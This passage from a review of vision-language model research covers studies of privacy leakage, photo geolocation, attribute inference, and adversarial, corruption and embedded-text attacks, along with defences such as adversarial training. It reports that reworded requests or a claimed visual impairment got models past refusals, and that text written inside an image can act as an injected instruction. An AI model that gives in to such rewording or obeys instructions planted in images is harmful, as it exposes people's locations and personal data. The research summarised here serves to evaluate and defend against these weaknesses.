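|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60.6% | 9.1% | 7 |
| Medium | 62.4% | 8.9% | 2 |
| Low | 69.0% | 5.3% | 0 |
| None (generated face) | 66.4% | 6.5% | 0 |

Models refused less often and disclosed more for well-known people, which Shahariar and colleagues attribute to memorisation. However, models supplied personal details for generated faces almost as often as for real people, so many of the disclosures about real people are probably invented too. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 gave personal data in about 26% of its answers for both celebrities and generated faces. The manual check of names and dates of birth found no correct answers for people with little online presence.

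This test shows little sign of real leaks about private people. Shahariar and colleagues argue that an invented address is still a failure, because the model should have refused. That is reasonable, since a false address can send an angry stranger to somebody else's door. But invented addresses need a different remedy from real ones, because removing personal data from the training set wouldn't stop a model from making them up.

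This test used small to medium-sized models, with at most 32 billion parameters. Commercial models may recognise more faces and refuse more requests. In one example in the paper, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro declined to give an address for a generated face, while the larger version of LLaVA-1.5 named a street.

### Working out where a photo was taken

Researchers have tested location more thoroughly than any other private fact, partly because they can check the answer on a map. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) removed the location data stored in photograph files from four datasets, then asked 25 models for each photograph's country, city, neighbourhood and exact coordinates.

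In the study's best-known result, GPT-4.1, the best model, placed 61% of images resembling social-media posts within 1 kilometre of their true position. On two sets of ordinary photos from the sharing site Flickr, it placed 23% and 19% within that distance. On street views from around the world, it placed only 11.6% even within 100 kilometres.

About 85% of the social-media-like images contain text. Inferring where a photo was taken is easy for a model that can read the name of a café in it and knows where the café is. The 61% figure is therefore better evidence about photos with signs in them than about photos of a bare hillside or a living room.

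Some models score poorly because they decline to answer. OpenAI's o4-mini failed to give a usable location 61% of the time, mostly because it refused. The larger o3 failed a third of the time but still named the right city more often than any other model, in 41% of cases on average.

In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) came closer to the situation that worries people by taking 500 iPhone photos in six parts of California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. They compared how well 13 models and 268 people recruited online could locate photos. The people could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of the task.

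Their main threshold comes from Californian privacy law, which treats a location as "precise" if it places someone within a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres). With one guess per photo, people located 6.0% of the photos this precisely, GPT-5 17.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.7%. The median error differed even more, at 37 kilometres for people and 4.4 kilometres for GPT-5, counting only the photos for which each gave an answer.

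Luo and colleagues also combined accuracy and willingness to answer in one score, measured in bits:

GLARE = 100 × [H(v) + v · log₂(A / (π · m · d))]

Here v is the share of photos for which the model gives an address, m and d are its median and mean errors in kilometres, and A is the land area of the Earth. The product π · m · d acts as the area left to search, and halving it adds one bit before the weighting by v. The remaining term, H(v) = −v log₂ v − (1 − v) log₂(1 − v), is at most 1. GPT-5 scores 1,634, with a v of 0.784 and a search area of about 154 square kilometres. People score 1,310, with a v of 0.991 and a search area of about 16,400 square kilometres.

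The paper concludes that most of the models outperform non-experts, but the result depends on the measure. Eight of the 13 models beat non-experts on the legal threshold, one by only 0.02 percentage points. Only four beat non-experts on the combined score with a single guess per photo. The Claude models scored below non-experts on both measures, largely because they gave an address for fewer than a quarter of the photos.

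A model may be able to answer a request that it refuses. GPT-4o gave an address for only 13% of the photos, but half of those addresses were within about 400 metres of the true location. When Luo and colleagues reworded the request, it answered for 74% of the photos it had declined and placed 11.6% of the declined set within the legal threshold. The declined photos were evidently harder to locate than the ones it had answered for at first.

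Luo and colleagues sorted the clues that three models cited in 596 cases where they had found the right metropolitan area. Architecture, vegetation and light were among the most common, along with street signs, licence plates and rubbish bins. Cropping out a house number would therefore not be enough to stop a model from working out where a picture was taken.

How much harm a correct guess does depends on what else the attacker knows. A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers one square kilometre, which can contain thousands of homes. A stalker who also knows what the front of the house looks like could search that area on foot, but someone with only a picture of a sofa probably could not. The models were less accurate on more sensitive pictures. They did best on people photographed in public, worse on private homes, and worse again on people photographed at home. They met the legal threshold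 for only 3.5% of photos where the clue was a reflection, such as one in a car door.

### Guessing income, work and health

The evidence is weaker for facts that leave no clear trace in a picture. For *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online. They asked several models and 60 human raters to infer each maker's gender, age, education, marital status, income, location and occupation.

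The paper describes the models as superhuman. Its most striking comparison is for occupation, where it reports that GPT-4o mini was right 77% of the time and the raters 30%. The 77% excludes the 96.5% of cases in which GPT-4o mini answered "unknown". Across all cases, the model was right about 2.7% of the time. The raters named an occupation for every video, so their 30% already covers all cases.

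Qwen-VL-Plus allows a fairer comparison because it usually answers. It named an occupation for 92% of the videos and was right for about 32% of all the videos, barely more than the raters. On income, it chose the correct one of six bands for about 25% of the videos, against 23% for the raters and 17% for random guessing. Qwen-VL-Max did clearly better than the raters on location, with correct answers for about 28% of all the videos, against about 21% for the raters.

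A model that often answers "unknown" can still be dangerous, because someone searching a million videos can ignore those answers and act on the rest. For such a search, 77% accuracy on a few videos is more useful than 30% accuracy on all of them. But the owner of any one video is much less exposed than the word "superhuman" suggests.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models' explanations by hiding the objects that a model had cited as evidence and running the test again. The explanations matched the measured effect of hiding those objects well for gender but poorly for several other attributes. Phones, for instance, tended to mislead the models even when cited as important. A user who asks a model which objects revealed something about them may therefore hide the wrong ones.

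There is little direct evidence on health. The video study didn't include it. Shahariar and colleagues asked about medical conditions, and the models refused about half of the time, but there were no medical records to check the other answers against. In many realistic cases a model wouldn't need to infer anything, because the information is already written on a prescription label or a hospital wristband.

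### Linking harmless details

A combination of details can identify a person even when no single detail does. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic result that postal code, date of birth and gender together are unique for 87% of the US population. Its example for pictures is a photo that shows a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive treatment device. Even if none of these names the patient, together they may leave only a few candidates, and an appointment list could then identify the patient.

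Tsaprazlis and colleagues built a scale for this kind of risk and tested eight models on 6,736 images. They found that leading models recognise obvious identifiers such as passports but underestimate the risk from combinations of details. The result is plausible, but the reference labels came from two AI models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. In a check on 65 images, models and people agreed less than 60% of the time about details that matter mainly in combination.

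The scale is also an odd measure of combined risk, because one detail from a higher level always outweighs any number of details from lower levels. A full name alone therefore scores higher than a postal code, date of birth and gender together, although many people share a name and few share all three of the others.

A caption can help a model work out where a photo was taken, and it is the easiest part of a post to change. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) tested ten models on 1,080 street views from South Korea. The best model placed 15.9% of them within 1 kilometre of the true location from the image alone, and 16.6% when the image came with an ordinary caption about the day's activities. When the caption mentioned the place or somewhere nearby, the figure rose to 56.5%. The researchers didn't test the captions without the images, so the model may have relied mostly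 on the text.

The largest test of linking is *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 50 models and 36 kinds of private attribute. It has two parts. The perception tasks ask a model to recognise, locate and copy out private details in 1,119 images. The reasoning tasks use 40 invented people, each with ten images and a written description, and ask the model to

- decide whether two images concern the same person;
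- infer one attribute of a person from another;
- follow a chain of clues, for example from a face to a place to an identity;
- match known details to the right person across several samples;
- connect details in a text with details in an image.

Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning, more than perception, drives the risk to individuals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.47 on perception and 0.83 on reasoning. These scores are not on the same scale, because the perception score depends partly on copying text exactly and drawing a box in the right place, while the reasoning score is mostly the share of correct answers, some of them to questions with few options. Reasoning also depends on perception, since a model can't link details it failed to read.

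Comparisons within one model family are better evidence. Qwen3-VL comes in a standard version and a "thinking" version that works through a problem before answering. Thinking raised the reasoning score from 0.85 to 0.87 for the largest model tested and from 0.83 to 0.87 for the smallest. Asking Llama 4 to reason through the evidence raised its score from 0.85 to 0.91. Explicit reasoning helps, but these models could link most of the invented people without it. The smallest Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, did about as well as the one with 32 billion, so this ability isn't limited to large, expensive systems.

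With GPT-5, by contrast, more reasoning lowered the score. It refused about 30% of the linking tasks at the low setting and about 68% at the high setting, so its score fell from 0.50 to 0.10. At the medium setting, it was right in 91% of the cases where it answered, so its low overall score reflects its refusals. At this setting, it refused 43% of the tasks in English and 56% in Chinese.

Using invented people makes the test ethical but also easier than real life. Sun and colleagues gave each person's images and text stable links, such as a face or a name. Real photos of one person may be years apart, blurred or mixed with pictures of other people, and may have no such link. The test scores measure what a model can do after somebody has gathered the right pictures, and gathering them may be the hardest part of profiling a stranger.

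Most of these figures also come from older models. The geolocation and video studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the four models in VisualLeakBench date from early 2026 at the latest. Newer models probably read and reason better, but GPT-5's results show that a model can also refuse more at a more capable setting. The older scores are therefore a poor guide to how much a current model will disclose.

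### The same abilities in legitimate use

A blind person who asks what a letter says wants the model to read the name, the address and the account number. VisualLeakBench can't distinguish this request from an attack, because its simulated user always claims to own the note. In a smaller test on 96 notes, Wang and colleagues changed the message so the user claimed to have a visual impairment. GPT-5.2's disclosure rate rose from 36.5% to 72.9%, and Gemini's from 54.2% to 83.3%. Claude's fell from 86.5% to 71.9%, and Grok's stayed at 18.8%.

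The paper treats the higher disclosure rates as a weakness, since anyone can claim to be blind. A blind user would think the model was working properly, and would have to show the letter to another person if it refused. The protective prompt that cut disclosure to zero might also stop a model from reading people their own post, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

Geolocation is also useful to investigators, such as a journalist checking where a video of an attack was filmed. Grainge and colleagues mention disaster response as another use, but they point out that the models do best on pictures like those people post about their own lives and worst on general street scenes, which emergency teams may have to rely on. The models would be more useful to a journalist working from a witness's post, because such posts often include shop signs and other text.

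Archivists often read a page for its personal details. A parish register consists largely of names and dates, so a model that refused to read out dates of birth could not transcribe it.

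## How small changes to an image change the answer

A chat model answers from the numbers its vision encoder produces, and a slight change to a picture can shift those numbers a lot. An attacker may compute the change, or a camera or software may introduce it by accident. Models also make mistakes on pictures that contain misleading text and on some unaltered photographs.

### Adversarial perturbations

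The best-known explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each colour value in the image by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The score rises most if they raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. The total rise is

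change in score = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, and n is the number of values. For an image, n is so high that even a tiny ε can produce a large total.

For example, a hypothetical classifier might decide whether a 224 × 224 pixel image shows a dog. The image has 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, and the budget is 4/255. The unaltered image scores −1, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts into a 27% probability of "dog".

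| Change to the image | Change in score | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27% |
| One value, by 4/255 | 0.000016 | 27% |
| All values by 4/255, each up or down at random | typically about 0.006 | 27% |
| All values by 4/255, each in the most effective direction | 2.36 | 80% |

Random changes to an image's pixel values mostly cancel out, because about half raise the score and half lower it. When all the changes push the score in the same direction, the effect is about 388 times as large, even though no pixel value changes by more than in the random case. This is why a model can stay accurate on images with random noise and still fail on almost every image an attacker has altered.

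The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds that a small change can flip a linear classifier's answer when the score is small compared with the length of the list of weights. In the example, the shortest change that brings the score to zero has a length of about 2.6. An image made up of 150,528 values near the middle of the range has a length of about 194, so the attacker has to change it by only about 1.3% of its length.

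Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the full range. The digits stayed legible. This change is far larger than 4/255, but such small images have few pixels over which the effect can add up. They also trained a deeper network on images with random noise as a possible defense. It still got 86% to 90% of the adversarial images wrong, about the same as the 89% for a network trained without noise.

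Deep networks aren't linear, and researchers disagree about how far the explanation applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly close to any given image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it tested were less linear in the harmful direction than in a random one. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, concludes that researchers still don't agree on the cause. The arithmetic above explains how tiny changes can have a large combined effect, but it doesn't fully explain what happens in a modern vision encoder.

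In a vision-language model, small changes to an image can combine to shift its embedding. In a matching model such as CLIP, this shift can be enough to change the label. In a chat model, the shifted embedding goes to the language model, which may then fluently describe something that isn't there.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared the image features that LLaVA's language model receives for an original image and for an attacked version that looks similar. With LLaVA's standard CLIP encoder, the cosine similarity between the two sets of features was only 0.53. With a vision encoder trained to resist attacks, it was about 0.95.

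Adding random noise to the attacked images raised the similarity for the standard encoder from 0.53 to 0.71, and many of the answers recovered. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the perturbation pushing the image into an unstable region, where even random noise tends to move it back towards the original. Ordinary images are more stable, so the same noise hardly affected the answers about them. The answers did not recover when attackers had full knowledge of the defence.

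### How often the attacks succeed

Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA on four sets of questions about images, with 500 images from each. The attacker had full access to the model and computed a separate change for each image.

| Attack | Budget | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.6% |
| Basic | 4/255 | 14.0% |
| Basic | 8/255 | 12.5% |
| Stronger | 8/255 | 0% |

Doubling the budget made less difference than improving the attack. The basic attack worked against a single correct answer, while the stronger one used several and then tried again on the images where it had failed. Two studies can therefore report very different results for the same budget. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions, Malik and colleagues' basic attack left LLaVA with 28.4% accuracy at 4/255. The stronger attack in *Robust CLIP* (2024) had left a similar version with 0.0% at 4/255 and 2.9% at 2/255.

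An attacker can also try to make the model give a specific answer. Malik and colleagues chose three false captions for each of 25 photographs. The attack got LLaVA to produce the chosen caption almost every time.

An accuracy of 0% means that someone with LLaVA's weights, enough computing time and control over the exact image file can alter practically any picture so that the model answers wrongly. Most users' photos have not been altered this way, so the 54.6% accuracy on unaltered images is a better guide to ordinary use, although it depends on how hard the test questions are.

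Attackers often have less access. In the 2024 benchmark B-AVIBench, Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that relied only on a model's written answers and could send it up to 1,500 altered versions of a picture. The attacks succeeded on an average of 50% of attempts across 14 open models, from 14% for OpenFlamingo-V2 to 91% for MiniGPT-4. These rates aren't comparable with those for LLaVA above, because the attacks had no fixed limit on how much they could alter the picture. Each attack tried to find any change that reduced the score to zero, then made that change smaller.

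These models are all old now, but comparing two of them shows that the encoder alone doesn't determine a model's robustness. OpenFlamingo-V2 and Otter both use a frozen CLIP encoder of the same type and input size, yet the attacks succeeded 14% of the time on one and 66% on the other. The parts added to the encoder, and how developers train them, also matter.

### Corruptions

The most detailed recent evidence on accidental changes comes from *VLM-RobustBench*, by Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026). They tested 11 open models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. The benchmark has 49 kinds of change, including blur, noise, weather effects, compression and rotation. Forty-two of these come in three strengths and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, have a single setting, which makes 133 settings in all.

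They used multiple-choice questions from two tests, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. Most MMBench questions are about what is visible in a picture, while MMMU-Pro questions require specialist knowledge and reasoning. The table gives average losses on MMBench for the nine models that answered directly, without a separate reasoning stage. Before any change, these models scored between 85% and 91%.

| Change | Strength | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
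|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlarging the image) | High | 30.7 |
| Elastic distortion (warping) | High | 25.3 |
| Turning upside down | Single setting | 10.3 |
| Inverting the colours | Single setting | 10.1 |
| Glass blur | Low | 8.1 |
| Mirroring left to right | Single setting | 6.9 |
| Converting to greyscale | Single setting | 3.2 |
| JPEG compression (Qwen and InternVL only) | High | 0.3–0.6 |

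Glass blur imitates the view through textured glass. At its mildest setting, people can still easily see what the picture shows, but it reduced the models' accuracy far more than heavy JPEG compression, which leaves visible blocks and smears. On the benchmark, mild glass blur turned correct answers into wrong ones on 8% to 14% of questions, depending on the model, compared with 1% to 4% for heavy compression.

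Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is how encoders divide an image into small square patches. An encoder learns what a patch normally looks like. Glass blur and warping rearrange details within and between patches, while compression and brightness changes leave most edges in place. This explanation fits the pattern of results, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

Glass blur lowered the Qwen models' scores by 7.0 points at the low setting but only 4.1 at the high one. Glass blur normally swaps neighbouring pixels and smooths the picture, but the benchmark's strength setting controls only the smoothing. Stronger smoothing may hide some of the disorder that the swapping causes. If so, the "low" setting is the more severe one for a model, even if it looks milder to a person.

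Some of the points lost on mirrored, upside-down and inverted images are not failures of the model, because the benchmark kept the same questions and correct answers after each change. If a question asks which object is on the left, mirroring the picture changes the true answer, and a model that describes the new picture correctly loses the point. The same applies to questions about colour after an inversion.

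At their lowest strength, most of the 42 changes did little harm. Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of them lowered the MMBench score by no more than one percentage point, or about nine of the sample's 869 questions. The risk comes from a few specific operations, some of them routine. For example, software often resizes an image before passing it to a model, and enlargement was the most harmful change for every model on MMBench.

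Losses on MMMU-Pro were generally smaller, but not necessarily because the models processed its images better. Without the image, they lost only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 46.7 on MMBench, so many of the specialist questions can evidently be answered, or at least guessed, from the text.

Extra reasoning didn't compensate for the altered images. The "thinking" version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 50.0% on the unaltered MMMU-Pro questions, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary version. After strong upsampling, the two scored about 27% and 26%. Larger models weren't reliably more robust either.

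The older B-AVIBench results show a similar pattern. Elastic distortion and glass blur lowered the 14 models' scores the most, by an average of 18% and 17%, while fog, frost and changes in brightness had almost no effect. JPEG compression lowered scores by 9%, so newer models may handle it better, though the two benchmarks use different questions and measures.

In B-AVIBench, MiniGPT-4 tied for the best result on corruptions, yet it was the easiest model to fool with a computed change.

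### Writing inside the picture

An embedded-text attack, such as attaching a paper label with the word "dog" to a cat, works because the model can recognize text in images. The attacker needs no computation and no access to the model.

In CLIP's training data, the words in a picture often appear in its caption as well. A photograph of a cereal packet usually shows the brand name that the caption mentions. An encoder that picks up printed words will therefore match more pairs correctly during training. This becomes a drawback when the words and the object disagree, as when a photo of a cat includes a label reading "dog". The label moves the image's embedding towards the caption "a photo of a dog", while the animal moves it towards "a photo of a cat". CLIP produces one embedding for the whole image, and the label may affect it more than the cat does.

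Jia and colleagues looked for this effect inside the models. Among other material, they used 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading printed or handwritten labels attached. They used heat maps to estimate which parts of a picture contributed most to the answer. In CLIP, the emphasis moved from the object to the writing, whether or not the writing was relevant. Some of the encoder's attention heads, the components that determine which patches influence one another, responded unusually strongly to text.

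The newer SigLIP 2 and BLIP-2 depended less on writing in the image. Their heat maps stayed mostly on the object when it was easy to recognise, and moved towards the text when the object was unclear. This is often sensible, since a person who can't identify a blurred box will also read its label. A model that ignored all writing would resist these attacks, but it couldn't read a letter or a form.

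The content of added text probably matters more than its presence. Saxena and colleagues tested text overlays and watermarks, and at the highest strength neither was among the five most harmful changes for any of the nine models. Their benchmark concerns accidental damage, so the added text was presumably not designed to suggest a wrong answer.

In a chat model, writing in an image can act as an instruction as well as suggest a label. The image's tokens reach the language model alongside the user's question, and the model has learned to follow instructions in its input. Nothing in this basic design makes it obey only the user's text and treat text in a screenshot as content to describe. Developers have to train the model to tell the difference, and a model that hasn't learned it well enough may follow an instruction that a stranger placed in the image.

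### Real photographs that models get wrong

Models also make errors on some unaltered images, which are known as natural adversarial examples although nobody made them to deceive a model. For example, a model may misidentify a dragonfly photographed from an unusual angle against a cluttered background.

ImageNet-A, the usual test, contains photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where people post pictures of wildlife. It includes only pictures that a classifier called ResNet-50 got wrong and for which it gave the correct label a probability below 15%.

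Models learn whatever helps them on their training pictures, including backgrounds and textures that usually accompany an object. These clues fail when the object appears somewhere unexpected. In Jia and colleagues' heat maps for ImageNet-A, CLIP's emphasis spread over cluttered scenes, while SigLIP 2's stayed closer to the main object. The researchers found no specific attention heads that caused these errors, so there may be no single component to repair.

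Accuracy on ImageNet-A is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor estimate of how often a model fails on ordinary photographs, because the set contains only pictures that were difficult for an earlier model. This applies even more to another test in the study, which used AI-generated pictures of ten kinds of animal. Jia and colleagues searched for descriptions whose pictures would mislead a classifier, such as green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. CLIP classified only 38% of the pictures correctly, but they all came from descriptions selected for causing errors, and subjects like green dogs rarely appear in ordinary photographs.

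### How a flaw spreads from one model to others

The strongest attacks on pixels need the model's weights, which the makers of commercial assistants usually keep secret. An attacker can instead compute the change on an open model and show the resulting image to a closed one. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that the same altered image often fools networks with different designs or training data.

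This works only if the two models respond similarly. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) explains that a change carries over when the direction that increases the open model's error also increases the other model's error. The part of a change that exploits a peculiarity of the open model does not increase the other model's error.

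Two products that contain the same frozen encoder produce the same embedding for an image, provided that both prepare the image in the same way. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, for example, combine the same CLIP encoder with different language models. A change to the image therefore shifts the embedding equally in both, although their final answers may differ. Replacing the language model with a larger one does not correct the embedding.

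The early demonstrations date from 2023, when many open chat models used CLIP or a closely related model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) used CLIP and BLIP to compute changes to images, then tested the altered images on other systems, including LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2. In one case, BLIP-2 described an altered image of an avocado-shaped armchair as a pencil drawing of a sports car. The researchers found that success depended heavily on how similar the tested model was to the one used to compute the changes.

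Encoders have since become more varied. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that InternVL3 uses an encoder called InternViT, Kimi-VL uses MoonViT, and Qwen2.5-VL has its own. This variety seems to reduce the problem without removing it. In a small test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), images altered to mislead CLIP succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP, 52% on a related encoder called EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The paper treats these rounded figures as indicative only.

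Small changes to an image also affect closed models from 2026, but the success rates depend on the method and the definition of success. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tested three earlier methods for making a model describe a different picture, chosen by the attacker. Under a strict standard for how closely the description had to match, the best of the three succeeded 0.9% of the time on GPT-5.4, 0.3% on Gemini 3.1 and 5.4% on Claude 4.6 and 4.7. These low rates don't show that the models described the original pictures correctly, because an answer can be wrong without matching the attacker's target.

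*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports clear gains over earlier attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) also reports higher success than earlier methods, and still describes closed-source models as vulnerable to images computed on open models.

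Companies rarely say which encoder a commercial model contains, so outsiders can't tell whether an error carries over from one model to another because they share an encoder or because separately trained encoders learn similar features. A company could solve the first problem by training its own encoder, but that would not be enough to solve the second.

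## Why robustness can cost accuracy

The most successful defence against adversarial perturbations is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on images altered to cause errors. This training reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and researchers disagree about whether that loss is inevitable. Most of the theory is about image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, so it applies only indirectly to chat models.

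### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss. The loss measures how wrong an answer is, and it is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out adversarial training as a min-max problem:

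min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the parameters, L the loss and E the average over all images x and their correct labels y. As before, δ is the change to the image and ε the perturbation budget. The inner part (max) is an attack, which searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer part (min) searches for the parameters that minimize the average loss under that attack.

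Training alternates between the two parts:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. For each image, search for the most harmful change within the budget, usually in several small steps that each raise the loss.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Repeat with a new batch and a new search, because the updated model has different weaknesses.

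If the search in step 2 missed the worst changes, the model would train only on weak attacks. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The searches found different changes with very similar losses, so a single search is usually about as good as many. This doesn't rule out rare, more harmful changes that such a search can't find.

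In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy models lose when trained for robustness on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained a separate model for each limit on how much an attack could change an image, then attacked the model within that limit.

| Budget | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
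|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Training against the largest budget lowered clean accuracy by 12.6 percentage points from the ordinary model's 92.2%. Using unaltered images for half of each batch reduced that drop to 7.5 points, but it also lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

### One reliable clue and many weak ones

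Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss with an invented classification problem. Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1, and the classifier has to work out which from a list of numbers, called features:

- One strong feature equals the correct class 95% of the time and the opposite class 5% of the time.
- Each of the many weak features equals the class multiplied by a small strength η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

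Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with a strength of 0.03. Each is almost useless alone, because its sign matches the class only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. For class +1, the average is typically 0.03, which is three standard deviations above zero, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03.

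| What the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after a shift of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Average of 10,000 weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Each shift is small compared with the noise in a weak feature, and much too small to change the sign of the strong feature. The shifts work because all 10,000 push in the same direction, as in the earlier dog classifier example.

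A cleverer combination of features can't avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for any classifier, if the attacker's budget is at least 2η,

robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) × clean error

where p is the probability that the strong feature is correct. For p = 0.95, the multiplier is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a clean error of 1%, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%. Both results match the figures in the paper. At 95% the limit is also 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the strong feature.

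The multiplier of 19 comes from cases where the strong feature points to one class and the weak features together point to the other. On unaltered data, this happens 5% of the time, and the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on only 1% of the data, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases. The attack makes the weak features look as though they came from the wrong class. They then disagree with the strong feature 95% of the time, and the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish these cases from ordinary disagreements, so it still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all cases.

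More training data wouldn't help, because the limit holds even for a classifier designed with full knowledge of the problem. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for another simplified problem, where adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, apart from one special case. These results concern particular kinds of data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, accordingly describes the trade-off as occurring for some distributions.

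Some evidence suggests that real images contain such weak features. Tsipras and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. An ordinary classifier restricted to the most informative pixels was fairly robust without any adversarial training. Adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness, as the theory predicts.

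Fine texture seems to be one of the weak clues in photographs. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of the same classifier on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy from 75.8% to 71.5% and made it respond less to details such as a dog's hair or an insect's wing. When the researchers replaced the textures in the photographs but kept the outlines, the adversarially trained version classified 11.1% correctly, compared with 6.9% for the ordinary one. It did worse than the ordinary version when they reversed the colours, so its advantage in recognising shapes didn't hold under every change.

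Losing fine detail could be a bigger problem for a vision-language model that reads documents, because small print consists mostly of fine detail. Itazuri and colleagues tested only object recognition, so their results don't show how large the effect would be.

### Errors close to the decision boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

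robust error = natural error + boundary error

The robust error is 100% minus the robust accuracy, and the natural error is 100% minus the clean accuracy. The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right in their original form but wrong after a permitted change. These images lie too close to the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another.

The model in the earlier example has 76% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, so its natural error is 24%, its boundary error is 36%, and its robust error is 60%.

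To show that natural error and boundary error can conflict, Zhang and colleagues constructed a problem in which every example is a single number between 0 and 1. They divided this range into segments of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every segment correctly has no natural error. But every number lies within ε of a segment with the other label, so an attacker can always change the classifier's answer, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

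Their training method, TRADES, lets the developer choose how much weight to give each part. It minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over permitted x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the model's output for the original image and f(x′) its output for an altered version. The first term is the ordinary loss, which is low when the model gives the right label. The second is low when the model gives similar outputs for the original and altered images, whether or not the label is right. It therefore pushes the decision boundary away from the images. The weight 1/λ sets how much consistency counts relative to correctness.

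The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 8.7% | 64.8% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 12.1% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 13.0% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
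| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 18.3% | 31.1% |

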